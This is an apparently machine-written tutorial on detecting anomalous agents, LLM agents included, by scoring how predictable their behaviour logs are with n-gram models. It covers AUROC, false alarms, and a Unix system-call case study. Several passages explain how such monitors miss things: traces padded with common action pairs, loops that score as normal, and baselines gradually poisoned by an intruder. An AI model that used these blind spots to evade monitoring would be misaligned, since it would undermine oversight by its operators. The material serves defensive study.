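# Detecting anomalous agents from the predictability of their behaviour logs

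## From behaviour logs to sequences of symbols

Log-based anomaly detection techniques search the record of what an agent did for signs of trouble. An agent here is anything that acts in a software system and leaves a log, such as a process (a running program), a user account, a script, or an LLM agent (a large language model that carries out a task in steps by calling external functions). An agent's behaviour log is the time-ordered record of its actions. Most agents repeat themselves often, so a statistical model of past logs can predict much of what they do next. A stretch of behaviour that the model predicts badly is worth investigating.

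An attacker who exploits a flaw in a file server can make the server's process run commands its programmers never intended. Someone with a stolen password can act through a legitimate account. An LLM agent can fail without reporting an error, editing the same file over and over, or it can follow instructions an attacker hid in a web page. Permissions offer little protection in these cases because the process, the account and the agent all hold valid ones, but their behaviour may still differ from their earlier behaviour.

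Signature detection, which security papers also call misuse detection, compares the log with patterns characteristic of known attacks and raises an alarm on a match. It has trouble with attacks that match none of these patterns. Anomaly detection instead learns normal behaviour from a baseline, a collection of historical traces, and treats deviations as possible intrusions, though a deviation may not be hostile. Michael points out in *Finding the Vocabulary of Program Behavior Data for Anomaly Detection* that there is no ground truth about what counts as an anomaly, and that two detectors can disagree without either being wrong because each one's model captures only some aspects of the world.

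The alarms therefore depend heavily on where the baseline comes from. In *Intrusion Detection Using Variable-Length Audit Trail Patterns*, Wespi, Dacier and Debar (2000) distinguish recording a program in live use from exercising it in isolation, in as many modes as possible. They chose the second because they wanted alarms only for behaviour outside the program's specification, and ran a test suite that covers every subcommand of a file-transfer server. A baseline from live use also produces alarms for legitimate functions that nobody used during the recording. The choice hardly arises for a human user or an LLM agent, because nobody has a test suite for everything either may properly do.

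### Whose trace, and which events

A sequence model works on strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. To turn a raw log into such a string, an engineer has to decide whose actions to group together, which events to record, how much of each event to keep, and what symbol to give it. The extract below follows an example from Wespi and colleagues. In it, ftpd is the file-transfer server, fingerd is another network service, and the number identifies the process.

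| Process | Program | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16415 | ftpd | FILE_Open |
| 18210 | fingerd | FILE_Read |
| 16415 | ftpd | FILE_Open |
| 18303 | ftpd | PROC_Create |
| 16415 | ftpd | FILE_Read |
| 18303 | ftpd | FILE_Close |
| 18303 | ftpd | FILE_Close |
| 16415 | ftpd | FILE_Close |

The order of events in the log mostly reflects how the machine happened to switch between processes. Sorting the events by process number, while keeping their time order, gives one trace per process. A translation table then assigns a letter to each kind of event: A for opening a file, B for reading, C for closing, and D for creating a process. Process 16415 becomes AABC and process 18303 becomes DCC. The fingerd event belongs to a different program, which has its own profile of normal behaviour. The detector translates any later event that is not in the table into a dummy character and treats it as unmatched.

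Wespi and colleagues used audit events, the operating system's security record. On most systems, these cover only some of the system calls (requests from a program to the operating system, such as opening a file). They preferred audit events because collecting them disturbs the machine less. They cite their earlier comparison in *Fixed vs. variable-length patterns for detecting suspicious process behavior* (Debar, Dacier and colleagues, 1998) as evidence that audit events allow equally good detection.

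Wespi and colleagues also collapse runs of the same letter, so that AABC becomes ABC and DCC becomes DC. They do this because a new ftpd process inherits a varying number of open files from its parent and closes them first, so the number of Cs at the start depends on the state of the machine. But collapsing runs also makes a process that opens two files in a row look the same as one that opens two thousand. The researchers do not claim that the collapsed sequence is equivalent to the original, and say they would drop the step if it harmed detection.

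Grouping by process is natural for system calls. Other logs can be grouped in several ways, and the choice affects which patterns appear. *Discovering Emergent Norms in Security Logs* (Pieczul and Foley) illustrates this with a web log of twelve requests to an order-processing site, made by three users over two days. Splitting the log by day gives two traces that mix requests from unrelated orders. Splitting it by order number gives three traces with the same pattern: place the order, fetch it, write the invoice, fetch the invoice. Splitting it by both user and order number gives six traces of two types, one typical of customers and one of the merchant.

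Each split exposes different anomalies. An attempt to fetch an invoice before it exists would stand out when the log is split by order number. If the symbols leave out the user's name, a customer's account that starts writing invoices would stand out only when the log is split by user. The common unit is a login session for human users and one run on one task for LLM agents.

### Free text and tool calls

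Many logs consist of sentences that programmers wrote for other people to read. He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing*, describe the usual procedure: parse the messages first, because their format is unstructured, and only then apply data mining. A log parser separates the fixed wording of a message, its template, from the parts that vary. The template becomes the symbol. Pieczul and Foley print kernel log lines from a machine joining a wireless network, and without their timestamps they reduce like this:

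| Log line | Words | Template | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| wlan0: authenticate with 38:60:77:7d:6c:4f | 4 | wlan0: authenticate with * | a |
| wlan0: send auth to 38:60:77:7d:6c:4f | 5 | wlan0: send auth to * | b |
| wlan0: authenticated | 2 | wlan0: authenticated | c |
| wlan0: associate with 38:60:77:7d:6c:4f | 4 | wlan0: associate with * | d |
| wlan0: RX AssocResp from 38:60:77:7d:6c:4f | 5 | wlan0: RX AssocResp from * | e |
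| wlan0: associated | 2 | wlan0: associated | f |

A normal connection then gives the same string, abcdef, every day. A human can see at once which part of a line is the address, but a program has to infer it. *Drain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents a parser of the same name that does this with a tree and processes lines as they arrive. The documentation of Logparser, a software toolkit that includes Drain, describes the steps. The first layer of the tree sorts messages by their number of words. The message's first words then determine which branch it follows to a leaf, which holds a few groups of earlier messages, each with its template. Drain compares the new line with those templates and adds it to the most similar group, or opens a new group if none is similar enough. Finally, it compares the line with the group's template position by position and puts a wildcard wherever they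 differ.

The first line of the table starts out as its own template, address included. Drain replaces the address with a wildcard only when the machine connects to a second access point and logs a line with the same first three words but a different fourth. Drain can also merge lines in this log that should stay separate. The "authenticate" and "associate" lines both have four words and share three of them. If the tree branches on the first word only and the similarity threshold is below three quarters, Drain merges the two into "wlan0: * with 38:60:77:7d:6c:4f". Two different steps of the connection then have the same symbol, and no later model can distinguish them.

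The messages in an LLM agent's log are the user's requests, the model's own text, its tool calls (requests to external functions, each with a name and arguments) and the results of those calls. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) maps each message to one symbol, using the first rule that applies. If the message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, the symbol is an action tag if the log has such tags, or the command if the agent writes its commands in code blocks. Any other message gets a symbol that combines the sender's role and the type of content.

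Suppose an airline's customer-service agent receives a request to cancel a flight, looks up the booking, explains the fee, gets the customer's consent and cancels. The trace might be: user text, get_reservation, tool result, agent text, user text, cancel_reservation, tool result. It omits all the wording, including the booking number and the size of the fee. Mapping a log to symbols also requires some knowledge of that log. Cho and colleagues wrote separate extraction rules for each of their twelve data sets and left discovering such rules automatically to future work.

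### How much detail to keep

Every conversion so far has discarded some information, and a smaller alphabet roughly indicates a greater loss. In the airline data of Cho and colleagues, the same agent has five symbols if the encoding includes only the role and type of each message, and 17 if it also includes tool names. With only five symbols, looking up a booking and cancelling it are recorded as the same event.

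An alphabet of 17 symbols still leaves out the arguments of each call. A coding agent might call read_file once on a test file in its project and once on the user's private login key. Reduced to tool names, the two calls are identical, so any model must give them the same score at the same place in the same trace. This limitation matters a great deal for detecting attacks on tool-using LLM agents.

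System-call logs have the same gap. Michael's detector used 181 types of call as symbols and discarded the parameters and return values. Some attacks consist of moving a file to a location that the local security policy forbids, and these left no identifiable trace because recognising them requires knowing the policy. Michael excluded these and a few similar attacks, leaving just under 93% of the attacks that gain unauthorised access or privileges.

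If each path becomes a separate symbol, the private key stands out, but so does every test file the agent has never opened before, and there is a new one of those every day. A larger alphabet also leaves the model fewer repeated examples of each pair of symbols to learn from. Five symbols allow 25 different adjacent pairs, 17 allow 289, and 181 allow 32,761. A baseline of 10,000 events therefore provides an average of 400 examples per possible pair with 5 symbols and about 35 with 17, but with 181 symbols fewer than one in three pairs could appear at all. The shortage is less severe in practice because most pairs never occur. In Michael's traces, any of the 181 calls could in principle have followed a given sequence, but the average number that did was in the low single digits.

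A compromise is to keep a category of the argument, so that read_file inside the project and read_file outside it are different symbols. This adds one symbol and detects the read of the key. But someone has to think of the distinction in advance, which somewhat weakens a method meant to work without anyone foreseeing the attack. Pieczul and Foley also object to fixing a single level of detail beforehand, because patterns visible at one level can disappear at another. Their program searches for the combination of attributes that yields the most stable patterns. In principle, the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and they tried it on moderately sized logs.

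### Units longer than one event

Individual events, such as opening or closing a file, are unremarkable. A normal trace is distinguished mostly by the order of its events, so detectors analyse runs of symbols. The simplest unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive symbols, which is extracted by sliding a window of length n along the trace one symbol at a time. In an example from Wespi and colleagues, the training trace ABCCABC with n = 3 gives a table containing ABC, BCC, CCA and CAB, with the repeated ABC counted once. A new trace, ABCCACC, has five windows, of which ABC, BCC and CCA are in the table and CAC and ACC are not.

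The window length is hard to choose. Longer windows are more specific to the program, so an attack is less likely to go undetected, but the table grows. Programs also have natural blocks of very different sizes. More than half of the ftpd traces that Wespi and colleagues collected began with the same 40 events, which a window of six or ten events cuts into overlapping pieces.

Variable-length patterns are meant to recover the blocks. In 1998 Debar and colleagues tested them using a technique that builds and prunes a tree of suffixes, and the preliminary results showed no clear advantage over fixed windows. Wespi and colleagues later used Teiresias, an algorithm from biology for finding recurring patterns in molecular sequences. A pattern has to be at least two symbols long and occur at least twice, and a shorter pattern inside a longer one counts only if it also occurs elsewhere. A second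 step keeps just enough patterns to rebuild all the training traces. For ftpd, the training data contained 167,187 patterns, of which 554 remained after the first step and 71 after the second. Fixed windows needed tables of 396 entries at length six and 702 at length ten.

Byte-pair merging, which language models use to assemble word fragments from letters, builds longer units out of shorter ones. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) applies it to the actions of coding agents. The program counts all adjacent pairs in the baseline, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol wherever it occurs, and then counts again. For example, a run of ten actions might be search_repo, read_file, edit, run_test, read_file, edit, run_test, edit, run_test, submit. With S, R, E, T and U standing for the five kinds of action, this run becomes S R E T R E T E T U.

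| Stage | Sequence | Most frequent adjacent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S R E T R E T E T U | E T, three times |
| First merge: P stands for E T | S R P R P P U | R P, twice |
| Second merge: Q stands for R P | S Q Q P U | none occurs twice |

Ten symbols have become five, and the two new ones, P ("edit, then test") and Q ("read, edit, test"), make sense to a programmer. In practice, the counts come from thousands of traces, and the program applies the resulting merges to each new trace in the same order. An agent that edits a file and submits it without testing leaves an unmerged E in its trace, which is rare if tests normally follow edits.

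Merging can continue until nothing repeats, so someone has to choose when to stop (Oderinwale stops at 192 units). Each merge also adds a symbol, which brings back the problem of thin data. Michael ran into this with system-call traces, where giving each repeated sequence, such as one produced by a program loop, its own symbol made normal behaviour slightly harder to learn. Replacing the repetitions with a single copy of the sequence worked better. On traces of the Unix program ps, preprocessing the repeats cut 125,872 events to 8,750 and 483 distinct traces to 161. Michael also used the units to filter alarms from stide, a fixed-window detector. Suppressing alarms that fell entirely inside a known unit reduced false alarms by about 20%.

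### False alarms and AUROC

Whatever the units, a detector gives each trace a score, and someone sets a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal traces (or events) that the detector flags. A detector that flags only 1% of normal traces still raises 100 false alarms a day in a system that produces 10,000 such traces daily.

In the ftpd experiment, Wespi and colleagues had 65 normal traces from simulated user sessions and seven attacks. With variable-length patterns, they scored each trace by its longest run of events that no pattern covered. The score was 0 for 47 of the normal traces, 1 for 14, and between 2 and 4 for the remaining four. An alarm at any uncovered event would flag 18 of the 65 normal traces, a false-alarm rate of 28%. Tolerating runs of one uncovered event lowers the rate to 6%, and tolerating runs of up to four lowers it to zero.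 The attacks scored between 13 and 36, so the detector still catches all of them.

Fixed windows of six did much worse at the strictest setting. A trace's score was the largest number of positions in which any of its windows differed from the nearest match in the table, and 54 of the 65 normal traces (83%) scored above 0.

A false-alarm rate describes a detector at a single threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, then measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomalous trace scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation. Here the attack scores higher in all 7 × 65 = 455 pairs of an attack and a normal trace, so the AUROC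 is 1.

The AUROC is also 1 for the fixed windows, where all seven attacks reached the maximum score of six and no normal trace scored above four. The case for variable-length patterns therefore depends on their wider margin, which AUROC does not measure. The margin is 13 against 4 for variable-length patterns and 6 against 4 for fixed windows. The evidence for it is weak, because Wespi and colleagues set the thresholds on the same 65 traces that they report, and most of the seven attacks reuse two scripts.

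An imaginary eighth attack, subtle enough to leave only one uncovered event, would score higher than 47 normal traces, the same as 14 and lower than four. Counting each tie as half, that gives 54 out of 65 pairs. The AUROC over all eight attacks would be 509/520, or 0.98, but the detector would miss this attack at the threshold that gave no false alarms.

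## How an n-gram model scores surprise

A table of windows records whether a run of symbols occurred in the baseline, but not how often, so a run that appeared once in ten thousand normal traces counts as much as one that opens every trace. An n-gram model keeps the counts and turns them into probabilities. It predicts each symbol from the n-1 symbols before it, and a trace scores higher when the model gave lower probabilities to what the agent did. The method comes from language processing, where the symbols are words or pieces of words. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the standard account.

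### Probabilities from counts

With n = 2 the model is called a bigram model and looks back one symbol. Its estimate of the probability that b comes after a is a share of past cases:

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

Here C(a, b) is the number of times b came directly after a in the baseline, and C(a) is the number of times anything came after a. For longer n-grams the formula is the same, but a stands for the last n-1 symbols. The formula leaves out everything older, a simplification known as the Markov assumption, which is false for most agents. A programmer who has just seen a fifth failed test probably acts differently from one who has seen only one, but a bigram model gives both the same probabilities for the next action.

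Take a coding agent with an alphabet of four symbols: read (open a file), edit, test and submit (hand in the work, which ends the task). An invented baseline of 300 transitions gives these counts:

| Current symbol | then read | then edit | then test | then submit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 40 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| edit | 10 | 20 | 65 | 5 | 100 |
| test | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

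Submit has no row because nothing follows it. The agent normally edits or reads on after reading, and tests after editing.

This table has no zeros, but real ones are full of them. Had the agent never gone straight from read to submit in the baseline, the estimate for that step would be 0, and so would the probability of any trace containing it, however ordinary the rest. Smoothing avoids this by reserving some probability for continuations that the baseline never showed. The simplest kind, add-one smoothing, pretends that every possible transition occurred once more than it did:

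P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

Adding V, the size of the alphabet, to the denominator keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1. In the example, every denominator becomes 104, and the probability of a test after an edit falls from 65/100 to 66/104, or 0.63.

The surprisal of a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A symbol with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain one has none. Adding surprisals amounts to multiplying probabilities, but it spares the computer from handling products too small to store. The smoothed probabilities, with surprisals in brackets, are:

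| Current symbol | then read | then edit | then test | then submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.39 (1.34) | 0.49 (1.03) | 0.09 (3.53) | 0.03 (5.12) |
| edit | 0.11 (3.24) | 0.20 (2.31) | 0.63 (0.66) | 0.06 (4.12) |
| test | 0.15 (2.70) | 0.35 (1.53) | 0.20 (2.31) | 0.30 (1.75) |

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The cross-entropy of a trace under the model is its average surprisal. For a trace with N transitions:

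H = -(1/N) × [log₂ P(second symbol | first) + log₂ P(third | second) + ...]

Two traces with the same four actions in a different order come out far apart:

| Trace | Surprisal of each transition (bits) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| read, edit, test, submit | 1.028, 0.656, 1.746 | 1.14 |
| read, test, edit, submit | 3.531, 1.531, 4.115 | 3.06 |

In the second trace the agent tested before it had changed anything and then handed in an edit that it had not tested. A detector that only counts actions cannot separate the two, because each trace contains every action exactly once. Under the bigram model the first order is about 54 times as probable as the second. (The opening read has no predecessor. Many programs put a start marker in front of the trace so that the model can score it too, which would add the same amount to both totals here.)

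Averaging matters because a sequence's probability shrinks as it gets longer. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (Fournier, Aloise and Costa, 2023) gives the example of two equally normal web requests, one of 16 system calls and one of 24, where the model assigns every call a probability of 0.95. The shorter request as a whole has a probability of 44% and the longer one 29%, so a threshold on whole-sequence probability would penalise longer requests. The average per call is the same for both.

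Some papers report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy. It is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. The two traces above have perplexities of 2.2 and 8.3. Guessing uniformly among the alphabet's four symbols would give a perplexity of 4, or a cross-entropy of 2 bits, so the model did worse than uniform guessing on the second trace.

Cross-entropy values mean little when compared across different sets of symbols. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (Caldeira, Brito e Abreu and colleagues, 2021) uses logs of what 37 students did in their code editor during a four-hour programming contest. With individual commands as symbols, cross-entropy fell from 4.2 bits without any context to 2.7 with longer n-grams. With broad categories of command as symbols, it fell from 2.2 to about 0.7. The second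 pair of values is lower because the categories removed most of the detail the model had to predict, not because the students behaved more regularly. A threshold of 2 bits would therefore mean something quite different in each case.

### Larger alphabets and longer contexts

Add-one smoothing works tolerably with four symbols but badly with a thousand. In a collection of restaurant queries with a vocabulary of 1,446 words, Jurafsky and Martin find that "to" follows "want" 608 of 927 times, a probability of 0.66. Add-one smoothing cuts that to 0.26 because it adds 1,446 imaginary observations to the 927 real ones. In a detector, this raises the surprisal of a normal step from 0.6 bits to almost 2 and narrows the gap between normal and odd steps.

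Add-one smoothing also gives novel steps mild scores where the baseline has the least data. With the four-symbol alphabet, a transition that the baseline never showed has a surprisal of 6.7 bits if the baseline has 100 observations of the current symbol, but only 2.6 bits if it has two. Adding a fraction instead of a whole count, with the fraction tuned on traces held out from training, reduces this distortion. Cho and colleagues used add-one smoothing for LLM agents with alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols, so the harm there is probably small.

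Longer contexts make the shortage of data worse. A trigram model, which looks back two symbols, has 4,913 possible triples to estimate with an alphabet of 17. Interpolation gets around this by mixing the long context with shorter ones:

P(c | a, b) = λ₃ × trigram estimate + λ₂ × bigram estimate + λ₁ × share of c overall

The weights sum to 1, and a program picks the ones that give the highest probability to a separate set of normal traces. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the trigram estimate, 0.3 for the bigram and 0.1 for the single symbol. If a triple never occurred in the log, but its last symbol follows the middle one half the time and makes up 20% of the log, that last symbol gets a probability of 0 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. Its surprisal is then 2.6 bits, whereas it would be infinite under the trigram estimate alone.

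Back-off uses the shorter context only when the longer one has no count. A proper back-off model first takes a little probability from the triples it has seen and reserves it for those it has not. A popular shortcut skips this step and multiplies by a fixed factor, often 0.4, each time it shortens the context. Its outputs no longer sum to 1, so their logarithms are not strictly surprisals, although they can still rank traces. Researchers have chosen the context length empirically, by measuring how much each further symbol of context reduces uncertainty (the conditional entropy).

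### Changed agents and irregular ones

It is tempting to read a high cross-entropy as a sign that the agent has changed. Part of the score has nothing to do with change, and a few lines of algebra separate the two parts. Let p(x) be the true probability that the agent does x at some point, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to x. On average, the surprisal at that point is

H(p, m) = -Σ p(x) log₂ m(x)

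Since log₂ m(x) equals log₂ p(x) minus log₂ [p(x)/m(x)], this splits into

H(p, m) = -Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/m(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖m)

H(p) is the entropy of the behaviour, the uncertainty that would remain even if the model were perfect. D(p‖m) is the divergence of the behaviour from the model, which is zero when the model matches the agent and positive otherwise. Lee and Xiang's *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* calls it relative entropy and uses it to measure the distance between two sets of audit data. The same identity holds for whole traces when each term is averaged over contexts, weighted by how often the agent is in each one.

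Four ways of behaving after a test, scored with the model above, show how the two parts trade off:

| What the agent does after a test | Entropy | Divergence | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the model predicts | 1.93 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Picks one of the four actions at random | 2.00 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Always goes back to reading | 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Always submits, whatever the result | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

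The unchanged agent scores 1.93 bits per step simply because its behaviour is irregular. An agent that now ignores whether its tests pass scores lower, even though its habits have changed completely. The score adds all sources of unpredictability together, so it doesn't show that one kind has replaced another.

One threshold for all agents works poorly because some agents are normally much more predictable than others. A nightly backup script may average a fraction of a bit of surprise, while an analyst exploring unfamiliar data averages several bits. A threshold high enough for the analyst would miss almost any change in the script's behaviour, and one low enough for the script would flag the analyst's normal work every day. Giving each agent, or each kind of agent, its own baseline and threshold removes much of the problem. Estimating the divergence directly would be better still, but one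 short trace doesn't contain enough data to estimate p.

### Loops that look normal

The identity also means that a stuck agent can look more normal than a productive one. An agent that only ever reads files scores 1.34 bits per transition, because reading again after reading is common in the baseline. This is slightly lower than the 1.46 average for an agent that cycles through read, edit and test. An agent that alternates between edit and test without ever getting its tests to pass scores 1.09, which is lower than the textbook trace's 1.14.

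A loop becomes less probable as it gets longer, but so does any other sequence. The model gives twenty read-to-read transitions in a row a probability of about 1 in 120 million, and twenty transitions of the productive cycle about 1 in 270 million. Cross-entropy averages surprise over the transitions, and that average does not show whether the steps were all the same.

Fournier and colleagues found a version of this in real traces of over two million web server requests, some normal and some recorded under six kinds of disturbance. They scored the requests by perplexity. A 4-gram model's AUROC was 0.226 when they switched off the reuse of network connections, and 0.009 when another program was overloading the processor. Both values are below chance, and at 0.009 nearly every disturbed request was more predictable than nearly every normal one. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network that also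 received the timing and other details of the calls, reached 0.985 on the requests made while the processor was overloaded.

Inverting the 4-gram score would have given an AUROC of 0.991, but only someone who had already seen an overload would know to do that. The inverted score would also have failed on a third disturbance, heavy disk logging, where the ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.986. Raising an alarm for both unusually high and unusually low scores is safer, but it produces more false alarms and still misses the loop of reads, whose score of 1.34 bits is neither unusually high nor unusually low.

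Detecting loops requires separate measurements, such as the trace's length, its number of distinct symbols, or the share of steps that return to where the agent has just been. Fournier and colleagues expect call counts and durations to expose an attacker who pads an attack with probable events. Their data support this. Overloaded requests took 13.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.7 for normal ones, so measuring duration would have caught the overloads that the 4-gram model missed.

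For LLM agents, Cho and colleagues built a monitor from two rules, one on how much a run cycles and one on how many distinct states it has visited. Of the coding runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, only slightly above the 84.3% failure rate across all runs. Flagging every run would have given a slightly better F1 (a combined measure of how many alarms are right and how many failures they cover), 0.914 against the monitor's 0.904.

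### From score to alarm

Each transition in a trace has a surprisal, and a detector has to reduce these to a single score it can compare with a threshold. Detectors usually take the average over the whole trace. This works well when the whole trace is odd, as when a stranger uses someone's account all day, but badly when a short attack sits inside a long normal trace.

Suppose the coding agent handles 100 tasks in one session, each with three transitions, and the log strings them together into 300 (ignoring the jumps between tasks). In 99 tasks it goes read-edit-test-submit. In one it goes read-test-edit-submit. The average for the session is

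(297 × 1.14 + 3 × 3.06) / 300 = 1.16 bits

A session without the odd task would have scored 1.14. No workable threshold fits into that gap.

A sliding window averages over only the last few transitions. With a window of three, the odd task scores its full 3.06 bits, and with a window of ten that includes seven ordinary transitions, it still scores 1.72. Scores from short windows vary more, since a couple of rare but harmless steps can fill the window. Short windows also give the detector many more chances to raise a false alarm. A log of 300 transitions contains 298 windows of three, and if each independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of normal sessions would trigger one. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 0.1%.

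The extreme version is to take the single highest surprisal, which avoids dilution by ordinary steps but does not average out noise. The odd task peaks at 4.12 bits, for submitting straight after an edit. But of the 37 submissions in the baseline, five came directly after an edit and two directly after a read, and all seven have surprisals above 4 bits. An alarm at 4 bits would therefore flag about a fifth of ordinary tasks, and practically every ordinary session of 100 tasks. The single highest surprisal also misses runs of steps that are each slightly unusual but very unusual together.

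None of these suits every attack, so some detectors compute several. Cho and colleagues give a classifier the trace average, the highest surprisal, the change from the first half of the trace to the second, the lowest transition probability and the share of high-surprisal steps. Such a classifier has to learn from examples of failed and successful runs, which most people watching for intrusions do not have.

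Without such examples, the threshold has to come from normal behaviour alone. The engineer scores some normal traces that the model has not learnt from and sets the threshold so that it flags a tolerable share of them. With 1,000 of these held-out traces, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A model gives artificially high probabilities to the traces it was built from, so a threshold set on those would be too low. If the detector uses windows, the engineer should use the score of the highest-scoring window in each held-out trace, because any window in a trace can cause a false alarm.

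Published results do not always meet this standard. Fournier and colleagues picked a separate threshold for each disturbance, using a validation set that contained both normal requests and examples of that disturbance. This shows what the score can do with a well-placed threshold, but nobody waiting for an unknown attack could place it that way. (The AUROC figures do not depend on the choice.)

The number of held-out traces also limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on N normal traces, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Wespi and colleagues collected 65 normal ftpd traces, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 4.5% even if the threshold had come from other data. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 normal traces without an alarm.

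### Why most alarms are false

Rates as low as 1 in 10,000 sound fussy until one works out what happens at 1%. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of normal sessions. Out of a million sessions:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms:

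P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

People tend to guess a much higher figure because they think about how good the detector is and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%.

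In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considers a small office network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector misses nothing, its false-alarm rate has to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering detection to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%, so the share depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 events, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expects the officer to stop looking at them. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to cite, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

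The argument is weaker for some uses of anomaly detection, as Axelsson concedes. Someone who works under a stolen identity leaves traces in far more than ten records, so the detector can accumulate evidence before it raises an alarm. A second check that examined only the flagged sessions would also face a higher base rate. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, 47% of the sessions it flagged would be true positives. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two detectors will often flag the same harmless but unusual session.

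An n-gram score is therefore better suited to choosing which traces a person or a slower program should look at first than to blocking sessions, because blocking 10,000 legitimate sessions to stop 95 attacks is almost never worthwhile.

### Harmless novelty and stale baselines

Better estimates would not remove every false alarm, because the model measures how improbable a trace is, not whether it is malicious. A new employee, a rare query or a software update all produce improbable traces, which correctly receive high scores. Fournier and colleagues therefore call their method novelty detection, and argue that most published work on anomaly detection should use that name too, because something else has to decide whether the novelty is harmful. A malicious trace can also receive a low score. Cho and colleagues point out that an adversary can construct a trace that keeps to the usual pairs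 of actions, which a model of pairs would not flag.

A baseline also becomes outdated when the agent's normal behaviour changes. Suppose the team that runs the coding agent starts requiring it to reread each file after editing and before testing. The standard trace becomes read-edit-read-test-submit. Moving from edit to read and from read to test were both rare in the old baseline, so the new trace averages 2.39 bits, about twice the old trace's average, and every task the agent does properly now looks suspicious.

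Lee and Xiang propose relative entropy as a routine check on whether a model still suits the data it is scoring. If recent logs as a whole have drifted from the baseline, the software or the tasks have probably changed, and the model needs new counts. An n-gram model is easy to update in this way, and adding 100 traces of the new kind to the example's counts lowers their average surprise to 1.00 bits.

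With automatic updating, an attacker can train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal, a risk Axelsson lists among the known problems of anomaly detection. The update adds an intruder's traces to the counts in the same way as legitimate ones, so an intruder who repeats an unusual sequence rarely enough to avoid attention makes it a little less surprising each time. Leaving flagged traces out of the update offers some protection, but it also excludes the legitimate changes that made the update necessary, so someone has to review the flagged traces and decide which belong in the baseline.

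## Case 1: system calls of Unix processes

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tested whether a program's system calls can reveal a break-in. They used sendmail, a complex program that sends and receives email on Unix machines and had several documented security holes in the mid-1990s. They took the idea from the immune system, which can distinguish the body's own molecules from foreign ones it has never encountered. They wanted a computer to recognise its own "self", meaning the normal behaviour of its programs. They recorded each process as a trace, an ordered list of its system calls without their arguments.

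### Privileged programs and short runs of calls

Most earlier anomaly detectors profiled users. Forrest and colleagues instead monitored privileged processes, which run as root, the Unix account with access to everything. A subverted root process can do more harm than an ordinary user, and outsiders try to break in through the root processes that listen for network connections. Root processes also do a narrow job in much the same way over time, whereas users change what they do. Ko, Fink and Levitt had already monitored such programs by checking them against a formal specification of permitted operations, but someone had to write that specification, whereas Forrest and colleagues only had to run the program and record it.

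A complicated program has so many possible paths through its code that each complete trace of its system calls is likely to be new. Short sequences of calls recur, though, because the calls sit at fixed places in the code and branches mostly put the same sequences in a different order. Forrest and colleagues expected a break-in to disrupt these sequences by pushing the program into rarely used error handling, replacing its code in memory, or making it start a new process.

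Their database consists of lookahead pairs. A program slides a window along the normal traces and notes, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. Their example looks three places ahead in this trace of eight calls (mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit):

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
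|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose that a new trace has open instead of mmap in fourth place:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four of the trace's pairs are not in the table. The first open is followed by another open three places later, and read is followed by an open two places later. The new open is followed directly by another open, and by getrlimit two places later. The trace has 18 pairs in total, because the first five calls are each paired with the next three calls, the sixth with the next two and the seventh with the last one. In general, a trace of L calls with a lookahead of k has k(L - (k+1)/2) pairs. The score is the fraction of pairs that are not in the table, which is 4/18, or 22%.

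That 22% is a share of unknown pairs, not a probability or an average surprisal. Because the table holds no counts, the method needs no smoothing, but it cannot detect a process that keeps repeating a rare but known pair. Forrest and colleagues mention a Markov chain with expected frequencies as possible future work.

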